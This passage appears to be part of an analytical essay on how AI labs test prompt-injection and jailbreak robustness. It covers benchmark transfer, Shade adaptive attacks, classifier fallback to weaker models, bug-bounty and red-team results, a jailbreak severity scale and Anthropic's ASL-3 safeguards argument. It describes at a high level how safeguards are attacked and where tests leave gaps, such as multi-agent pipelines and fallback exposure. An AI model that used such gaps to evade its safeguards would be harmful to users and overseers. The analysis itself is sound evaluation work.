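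They also ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that first worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that first worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A benchmark made mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look nearly invulnerable.

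### The September 2026 results

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a version of the benchmark for which Gray Swan removed duplicates from the competition entries and selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, and are meant to cause irreversible harm such as stolen data, deleted files or unintended payments. The card gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The table compares these figures with the formula.

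| Model | k = 1 | k = 10, reported | k = 10, formula | k = 15, reported | k = 15, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

For Fable 5.1, rounding explains the whole gap. Anthropic's underlying counts add up to five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and with that rate the formula gives the reported 0.7% and 1.0%. For the other two models, rounding can't explain the gap at 15 attempts. Even if Opus 5's true single-attempt rate were 0.35%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.4%, the formula would give 5.1%. The likely reason is again that attacks succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

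Fable 5.1's rate is also based on only five successes. If the runs were independent, its true rate on these attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. Even the top of that range is well below Opus 5's rate, so the improvement on this benchmark is probably real.

The overall figure also combines surfaces with different success rates. At 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. In the competition, Opus 4.5 also did worst in computer use, although most other models did worst in tool use.

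Anthropic reports that the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and that most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is a little uneven because Gray Swan ran the Claude models with standard misuse classifiers but without the safeguards specific to prompt injection. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which Anthropic notes may or may not include additional safeguards. This difference in testing probably doesn't change the ranking, since the gap is so large, but it makes the exact ratios unreliable.

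### Leaving out the models that people attacked

Anthropic reports benchmark results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. Participants tailored their attacks to the target models, so those models do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that nobody had attacked. Without this rule, a new Claude model would have an unfair advantage over an older rival model that had been a target.

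The rule makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that all the published rates are for attacks written for other models. In a new competition, participants could study Fable 5.1's replies and adjust their attacks, and they would probably succeed more often than the 1,804 existing attacks, which succeeded 0.1% of the time. The rule also removes some older models from the chart, so readers can't follow progress over several generations.

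Training could widen the gap between the success rates of old and new attacks. Gray Swan gives each partner lab the attacks on that lab's models and on open-weight models, to support research on robustness. If a lab trains on this data, its next model will do better on a benchmark built from the same competitions than it would against new attacks.

### Runs that an older model answered

In Fable 5.1's test, Anthropic's classifiers against cyber misuse sometimes wrongly flagged requests as dangerous and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback happened in 23% of runs on the Gray Swan benchmark and in roughly half of the coding runs. Customers get the same fallback, so the result fairly describes the product but is less informative about Fable 5.1 itself.

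Anthropic concludes that fallbacks do not reduce robustness on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four times in 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered, so the two rates are almost equal. But five successes are too few to rule out a large difference. The comparison also partly reflects the difference between coding and computer use. Fallbacks were concentrated in coding, where attacks seldom worked, while Fable 5.1 answered most of the computer-use requests, where attacks worked more often.

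Fable 5's fallback rate was 60%, and Anthropic gives success rates of 1.13% for runs that the older model answered and 1.43% for the rest. Both are about twice the 0.6% that the card reports for Fable 5 at one attempt, so the three numbers can't all be plain averages over the same runs. Perhaps one calculation weights every run equally and the other weights every scenario equally.

To tighten security around more capable models, Anthropic now requires external evaluations to keep the classifiers on. Outside testers therefore can't settle such questions by measuring the newest model's resistance without them.

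### The same model against a stronger attacker

Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic warns in the card against relying on fixed sets of known attacks. The Gray Swan benchmark is such a set, so readers need to consider the card's other tests alongside the claim that Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's "most robust model to date" on that benchmark.

For two of those tests, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its own successes and failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts per scenario. It later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios out of 40 in which at least one did. Probes are an additional safeguard that inspects tool results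 before the model acts on them. All results are for models with "thinking" on, meaning they reason in text before they answer.

| Model | First attacker, no probes | First attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
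| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

In coding, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 is 0.3% on the Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts, and 56.87% per attempt by the stronger Shade attacker. Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark and clearly less robust against the Shade attacker. The probes greatly reduce the share of attempts that succeed, but they reduce the share of scenarios broken much less. With probes on, the Shade attacker still broke Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

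Anthropic considers this test highly permissive. Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's setup, and making 200 attempts would increase the risk of detection. Those are good reasons not to read 56.87% as the chance of a real breach. But real attackers can practise too, because anyone can buy access to a Claude coding agent and try attacks on it before targeting somebody else. The test was also lenient on the new models in one respect, because Shade could not adapt to them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result and for using the stronger attacker in its main coding test from now on.

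Fallback affects these figures far more than the benchmark figures. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. In the second, it answered about 64%, and all the successful attacks occurred in those responses. This implies that the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 nearly nine times out of ten. Fallback, a safeguard against misuse, had made customers more exposed to prompt injection by sending their requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

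### What zero successes can establish

None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the second Shade test led to a successful attack. Zeros like this one invite the conclusion that a model is immune, but there is a simple way to calculate what they rule out. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound:

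p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%, because if attacks worked in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a test of this size would still find none about one time in 20. The result is good, but it is consistent with a true rate of 2% as well as with zero.

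An attacker's attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of scenarios is a safer value for n than the number of attempts. Counting ten attempts at each scenario as 1,290 independent trials would lower the bound to 0.23%, but that would overstate how much the extra attempts help.

The bound also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of real use. But people at the lab pick the scenarios, while real attackers look for cases that nobody has tested. A zero can also depend on the test conditions. Anthropic's browser test in September used 110 scenarios, with attacks that testers had developed against the older Opus 4.7. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. When Anthropic switched off all safeguards against injection, attacks succeeded in 7 scenarios, or 6.4%. The auto mode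 result is the better guide to the product, which always runs at least the probes, and it gives a bound of 2.7%.

For the 2,826 requests to Fable 5.1, the formula gives about 0.1%, but it assumes a fair sample, and this one clearly wasn't, because the classifiers had removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. Fable 5.1 may be very robust, or it may have received only the milder attacks, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

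### Why figures from different cards do not compare

Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The Decoder reported that the attack success rate against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% at 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Less than six weeks later, the system card for Fable 5.1 listed a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts on a benchmark of the same name.

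Two things had changed. Anthropic left out some older models, which let it add nine scenarios and 670 attacks that it had previously excluded. The earlier set must therefore have had 28 scenarios and 1,134 attacks, so the number of attacks grew by 59%. Gray Swan also ran Opus 5 with fallback for the first time, so Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5.

The new attacks are probably the main reason for the higher rate. Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% on the July set, so fallback alone could have raised Opus 5 from 2.0% to 4.8% only if Opus 4.8 had answered roughly 80% of the requests. For Fable 5.1 that share was 23%, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. The 80% estimate is rough because it assumes that fallback affects all kinds of attack equally, but it is far above 23%.

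On the same attacks, the rate fell from 4.8% to 1.0%, but comparing the 2.0% in one card with Fable 5.1's 1.0% in the next would suggest that it had only halved. Comparing results from different attacks can also make a model seem to have become far worse. Digital Applied (2026), reviewing Fable 5's original card from June, gave the success rate of adaptive coding attacks on the model as 0.41%. The September card gives 9.70% for Fable 5 against the first version of Shade. Both tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

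Fallback accounts for some of that difference, because Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests in the September test. But Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of only 2.09% in the June test, so the attacker, the scenarios or the settings must also have changed.

At least one setting did change. Gray Swan discovered that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, and the September card corrects this. In computer use, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without. Against Sonnet 5 in coding, though, the first attacker did slightly better with thinking on.

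Results are also hard to compare between developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's model, gives results from a Shade test that Gray Swan built from 85 recorded agent sessions. It says comparisons with other models need caution because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. An attacker trained this way should be better at breaking Claude, which would make other developers' models look more robust than they are. Replaying one model's recorded session on another model can also cause behaviour unrelated to the attack.

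The safest comparison is between rows of the same table in one card, with the same attacks, attempts and settings. Even then, because of the fallbacks, the results in a row labelled with one model's name may come largely from another model.

### Newer Claude models and other labs

Anthropic has since released two more models. According to the Opus 5.5 card, from 22 September, that model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes strong safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Classifiers for these two kinds of misuse caused fallbacks in Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Fable 5.2's card has its own section on prompt injection. Fable 5.1's attack success rates should not be used for Fable 5.2, particularly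 if the classifiers or the fallback model have changed.

*GPT-Red* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack other models, and uses it to test its own.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

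For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reported robustness instead of attack success. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the October figures as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones, which correspond to attack success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. Although the robustness scores differ by less than three percentage points, indirect attacks succeeded a few hundred times as often as direct ones. The indirect figure is the one that matters when deciding whether to let GPT-6 Sol read email.

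OpenAI's 2.87% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.1% or 56.87%, because each number comes from a different attacker in different scenarios. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses so that it can fix them before release, so its models may do better against GPT-Red than against a new attacker. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 had the same problem.

The comparable figures for Google's models again come from outside tests, such as the 9.2% attack success rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash in Anthropic's card. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with successful attacks on the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss, but if it is right, a model that attackers can break would have a 0% attack success rate on other benchmarks.

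## Red teaming and bug bounties

In prompt injection benchmarks, labs run a list of attacks and count how many work. For deliberate misuse, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack, labs rely more on skilled people or programs to search for ways past the safeguards for a stated number of hours or attempts. The labs then report what the search found, which is usually nothing or very little.

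Anthropic has published detailed results of this kind for the safeguards meant to stop Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from helping with cyberattacks. In both models, a probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious traffic, and a separate classifier then helps determine whether to block it. The testers' task was to get harmful help from the model despite these safeguards.

### The tests of Fable 5

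In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5, Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which work for one cyber task, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all of them. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because an attacker who has one doesn't need to start again for each new task. The card covers eight tests:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, later some steps of longer malicious tasks |
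| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | About five days on each of two approaches | One exploit for a Firefox vulnerability, jailbreaks on several simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
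| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

The public bounty's conditions favoured the defence, so its results are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's, because only the private bounty gave access to Fable 5. They had no programmatic access to the model, so they couldn't run large automated attacks. When the safeguards blocked them, they couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Anthropic lists all these limits in the card.

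Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts took roughly 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each, so many must have been quick variations on an earlier idea. Such attempts have some value because real attackers make them too, but they are very different from 1,000 hours of expert work.

A bounty pays only for success, so people tend to give up when success is rare. The private bounty had this problem, and Anthropic continued it as a red-teaming job with hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged. A lab that wants to find rare jailbreaks probably needs both hourly pay, which makes it worthwhile to spend a week on an approach that may fail, and an open bounty, which brings in more people with more varied ideas.

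Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so a tester who made no progress was probably stopped by the safeguards rather than by the limits of the model. The automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, compared with 5% with Fable 5. Unlike the bounty participants, this attacker got feedback from every block and could rewind the conversation.

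### Why hours do not bound the risk

A bound similar to 3/n for zero successes in n trials applies to hours of testing. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in T hours is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/T per hour. For the bounty's 1,000 hours, that is up to about one every 330 hours. At that rate, equally skilled attackers who spent a total of 10,000 hours could expect to find about 30, though they would need only one because whoever found it could share it.

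Assuming a steady rate of discovery is also unrealistic, because attackers build on what they learn. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, although they could not reliably get the model to complete such a task from start to finish. They were still working on that when Anthropic released the model. A report written after the first few hours would have missed the more serious finding, and it is unknown what more testing would have found.

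The institute warned against using the time its testers took to judge how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because they had little time and had to adapt their methods to a new setting. In the same card, Anthropic wrote that it expected its classifiers to last for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". In the institute's tests, the classifiers lasted hours against single questions, but held against complete attacks by an agent for the few days the institute had. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use", which fits the result for complete attacks much better than the result for single questions.

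Testers' skill can matter more than the hours they spend. The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 answered none of the harmful requests. The institute's testers developed their own jailbreak and got answers the same day. This is again the difference between static and adaptive tests. A 0% success rate for known jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model will resist a competent attacker who has a few hours to develop a new one.

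### The tests of Fable 5.1

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic had Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs repeat the tasks from earlier cards, this time on the new model itself instead of a stand-in. Each task required reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. The testers got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. By the formula above, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak is consistent with a rate of one every 25 hours.

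10a Labs ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. The card gives no hours for this work, while the June figures for 10a Labs include hours but no number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether 10a Labs put in more effort the second time.

Gray Swan used its automated attacker, Shade, on two further sets of tasks. In 24 scenarios, each with one file of vulnerable code, Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic permits, but not to write a working exploit. Gray Swan also used Shade to seek information on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which both attackers and defenders might ask. Shade got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero out of 100 is a good result, but it is still consistent with a true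 rate of up to 3% on harmful questions of this kind.

Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's own automated attacker. Anthropic had removed two tasks from this test and added seven, so it reran the older models instead of reusing their old scores. This makes the comparison much more trustworthy than one between scores from two separate system cards.

Overall, the September tests had a better target than the June tests but involved less effort. The card's section on them includes no new bug bounty figures and no result from the UK institute, whose testers had made the fastest progress in June.

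OpenAI relies on similar evidence, and reported a fall in jailbreak resistance for GPT-6.2. A lab can detect such a fall only by testing successive models in comparable ways, so it has good reason to keep the same testers and tasks from one release to the next.

Repeating the tests would be especially useful for Claude Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocked requests fell by 55% in early testing, while Anthropic maintains that the safeguards have not become weaker. Both could be true if the earlier classifiers blocked mostly harmless requests. But the block rate would also fall if the safeguards missed more attacks, and the tests of Fable 5.1 can't show which happened because Fable 5.2 has different safeguards.

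### Who decides what counts as a break

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks in Fable 5.1 across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one session the model had done something its policy permits outright. The other ten sessions consisted of requests that the policy also allows. Six of these produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers produced one, but only with the help of a second, less capable model.

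There is a good case for Anthropic's reading. A classifier that blocked every harmless request that might contribute to an attack would block a great deal of ordinary programming. Fable 5.1 was not given the overall aim in these sessions, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated it. According to Anthropic, the second model supplied the critical steps every time, and the testers had to do a lot of manual work on approaches that suited only one task. Anthropic had also used a similar criterion before, so it did not invent the idea to explain away an awkward result. The rules of the June bug bounty required the tested model to do all the key intellectual work.

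The argument against this is that an attacker cares whether the exploit works, and it worked in four sessions. It is also not obvious that using a second model should disqualify a break. In the same part of the card, Anthropic's definition of jailbreaks includes "multi-agent pipelines", setups that combine several models or copies of a model. A safeguard that judges requests one at a time may miss the kind of misuse that matters, even if every decision follows the policy.

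I would put most weight on whether Fable 5.1's help made a difference.

Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, but the card reports no test of this. A simple test would be to give a less capable model the same four tasks, with the same human effort but without Fable 5.1. The four sessions would hardly matter if that model succeeded, but if it failed, this would show that Fable 5.1 had supplied something the attacker needed and that the safeguards had not blocked it.

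Anthropic also wrote the policy, hired the testers and reviewed their findings, and the card doesn't record whether Trajectory Labs agreed with the review. The policy can also change between models. Anthropic lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1 but allowed this only in part with Fable 5, so the same output can count as a break for Fable 5 but be permitted for Fable 5.1.

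Anthropic is probably right that these four sessions posed little danger, because the vulnerabilities were already public. But "no exploit using Fable 5.1 alone" is a narrower finding than "the testers could not produce an exploit". Readers can see the difference only because Anthropic published the number of candidates and its reasons for rejecting them.

When outsiders report a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether it succeeded. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that in June Anthropic examined one researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Claude models with a toolkit that scores the responses itself, so the developer doesn't decide whether a jailbreak worked, but readers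 have to rely on the toolkit's scoring.

### Four axes of severity

A simple count treats a trivial jailbreak and a disastrous one alike. After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in June, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, according to Quartz (2026). The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
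|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | No gain over those tools | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | A great deal of skilled work | Very little work |
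| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic can't lower the calculated level, but can raise it if it seems too low for the real risk, for example when there is no quick fix.

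Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find it in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0 today.

This makes sense as a measure of harm, but it complicates the tests. Trajectory Labs worked on public vulnerabilities, using tasks that Anthropic had designed for older models to complete, so a break on one of these tasks shows little capability gain almost by definition. The tests can show whether the safeguards hold, but they are unlikely to reveal a critical jailbreak unless the testers also try the same technique on harder tasks.

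Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. The article calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The article also argues that a scale owned by the labs will have a credibility problem, because they would be rating failures of their own models. Its author would prefer that an independent body own the scale, such as the security organisation OWASP, and discloses being a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project. The objection to lab ownership is sound regardless of that interest, particularly because the scores require judgment.

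### "No critical severity jailbreak"

Anthropic writes in the September card that it has found no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and that this is still true of Fable 5. The UK institute's testers had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours, and Trajectory Labs had used a model with Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5 could still be true, because it covers only critical severity jailbreaks. The same wording for Fable 5.1 therefore doesn't mean that no jailbreak was found.

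Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A jailbreak that unblocked every cyber task but took experts months to find might not count as critical. Trajectory Labs' report that it found no universal jailbreak is therefore a stronger statement about the same model than the one in the card's summary, though it covers only 74 hours of testing by one company.

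A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 on the discoverability axis, and red teamers under contract normally keep their findings confidential. If one of them found a universal jailbreak, it could rank below critical while nobody else knew about it, unless it was so easy to find that others soon would or Anthropic chose to raise the level. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but less suitable for telling the public how well the safeguards work, because the jailbreak exists whether or not others know about it.

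Anthropic could avoid most of this ambiguity by publishing the number of jailbreaks found at each level and the effort behind them. The September card doesn't include this breakdown, so a reader can't tell whether the worst known jailbreak of Fable 5.1 is at level 0 or level 3.

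## Written arguments that the safeguards are good enough

Labs explain in safeguards reports and risk reports why they think a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Even if a red team searches for 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the lab still has to decide how much resistance is enough and whether the testers resembled the attackers it worries about.

A written argument that safeguards are good enough has four parts. The claim is what the lab wants to show, such as that a model is safe enough to release. The standard defines "safe enough". The evidence is mostly test results, and assumptions link it to the claim. The assumptions can matter more than the results. For example, a jailbreak that works for one day is a minor problem if a would-be poisoner needs months of help from a model, but a serious one if they need only an afternoon.

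In aviation and nuclear power, a full argument of this kind is called a safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

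### Anthropic's Level 3 deployment report

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is 25 pages long and has all four parts. It accompanied Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections. The company's policy required safeguards that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

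The policy doesn't define how robust the safeguards must be. Anthropic took it to require identifying the most likely ways AI could help people get and use such weapons, and putting "significant obstacles" in their way. It acknowledges that a stricter reading could require protection against every path, or obstacles that never fail. Its best argument against that reading is that the policy also requires monitoring and rapid repair, which would make little sense if the safeguards had to be perfect. That seems right, but deciding what counts as "significant" still requires judgment, and Anthropic wrote the policy, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. Anthropic sets no numerical target because it thinks nobody can yet quantify the real-world risk.

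In its main analysis, Anthropic considers an attacker with basic scientific training who needs dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. This person would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and accurate. Anthropic excludes attackers who need only brief help, but admits that it can't be confident how likely they are.

The model's refusal training and the classifiers stop attacks in progress. Slower classifiers scan for jailbreaks afterwards, a bug bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and outside firms monitor forums and black markets. Anthropic then retrains the classifiers against the jailbreaks found. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly, as well as on the safeguards resisting them.

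| Claim | Evidence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users need long, sustained help | Consultation with experts | Very little, because the detailed threat models are internal |
| Universal jailbreaks are hard to find | Human attacks on earlier classifiers, automated tests of newer ones | The figures and the stated differences between the systems |
| Jailbreaks make the answers worse | Graded answers and a trial with 24 people | The average grades and the design of the trial |
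| Anthropic can repair the classifiers quickly | A retraining experiment | The method, which others could try on their own classifiers |
| Other routes to a weapon are unlikely | Mostly Anthropic's judgment | The reasoning only |

The best evidence for the second claim comes from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, taking 50 hours on average. But Anthropic never deployed the classifiers used in the challenge. The ones it did deploy were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms. They also covered only biological weapons at first, according to Anthropic's companion report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

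Anthropic ran old and new classifiers on a fixed set of attacks from earlier bounty testing. An older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming scored 93.1%, and the release candidate scored 98.3%, so the share of failures fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. This is encouraging, but a static test doesn't measure how well the new classifiers withstand new attacks. Anthropic reports that people who attacked the newer classifiers found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", but it doesn't report how many hours they spent.

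### Worse answers and quick repairs

Anthropic also argues that a successful jailbreak is less useful than it looks, because it makes the model's answers worse. In the public challenge, graders gave points for each relevant detail. The average scores for jailbroken answers to the eight questions added up to 38.7 points, about 69% of the 55.95 points earned by a model without safeguards.

Anthropic writes that the unguarded model's scores were "consistently much higher", but on the second question that model averaged 4.4 points and the jailbreaks averaged 4.8. A bigger problem, as Anthropic points out, is that participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. On seven of the eight questions, their average was less than one point above it. The gap between the unguarded model and the jailbreaks may therefore depend more on where Anthropic set the passing score than on how much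 the jailbreaks damaged the answers.

The trial is better evidence because it measured what people could do with the answers. Twenty-four novices each had to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak. Specialists graded the plans. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. But with only eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would work as poorly.

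To support the claim about repairs, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, and tested it on the later ones. The later attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false alarms on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying it could take days. Splitting by date makes sense because defenders also have to learn from past attacks to stop future ones. But both sets of prompts came from the same red-teaming exercise, so a truly new technique would be a harder test.

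### One day in five to ten

The report's most specific prediction is that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on one day out of every five to ten, or less. Anthropic doesn't show how it reached this figure, but the arithmetic behind any such estimate is simple, as long as the periods of exposure don't overlap:

share of days exposed = days to fix a jailbreak ÷ days between new jailbreaks

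Anthropic expects that it can often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days. Exposure on one day in ten would then mean a new public jailbreak every ten days if each fix takes one day, or every 100 days if each takes ten. The report contains no estimate of how often new jailbreaks appear, so a reader can't tell whether the prediction is cautious or optimistic.

Even if the prediction is right, someone working on a weapon for ten weeks would have access to a jailbreak on 7 to 14 days. They could easily ask dozens of questions in one day, but they couldn't come back for advice each time something went wrong in the laboratory. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that they would need sustained help, which is the part readers are least able to check.

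Anthropic discusses six other routes more briefly. An attacker might find a private jailbreak, buy one, abuse a trusted user's exemption, steal the model, use a copy that somebody else stole, or piece together an answer from harmless-looking questions. Anthropic considers each route unlikely and gives reasons, but no estimates. It also acknowledges that protection is weaker against weapons it did not focus on.

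### The argument about stolen models

Someone who steals a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, can run the model without its classifiers. Anthropic therefore argues separately in the companion report that it is well protected against "most attackers" who might try to steal the weights.

Anthropic's standard covers attackers such as criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model weights. These include the employees who could most easily take the weights. Some controls still apply to them. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time.

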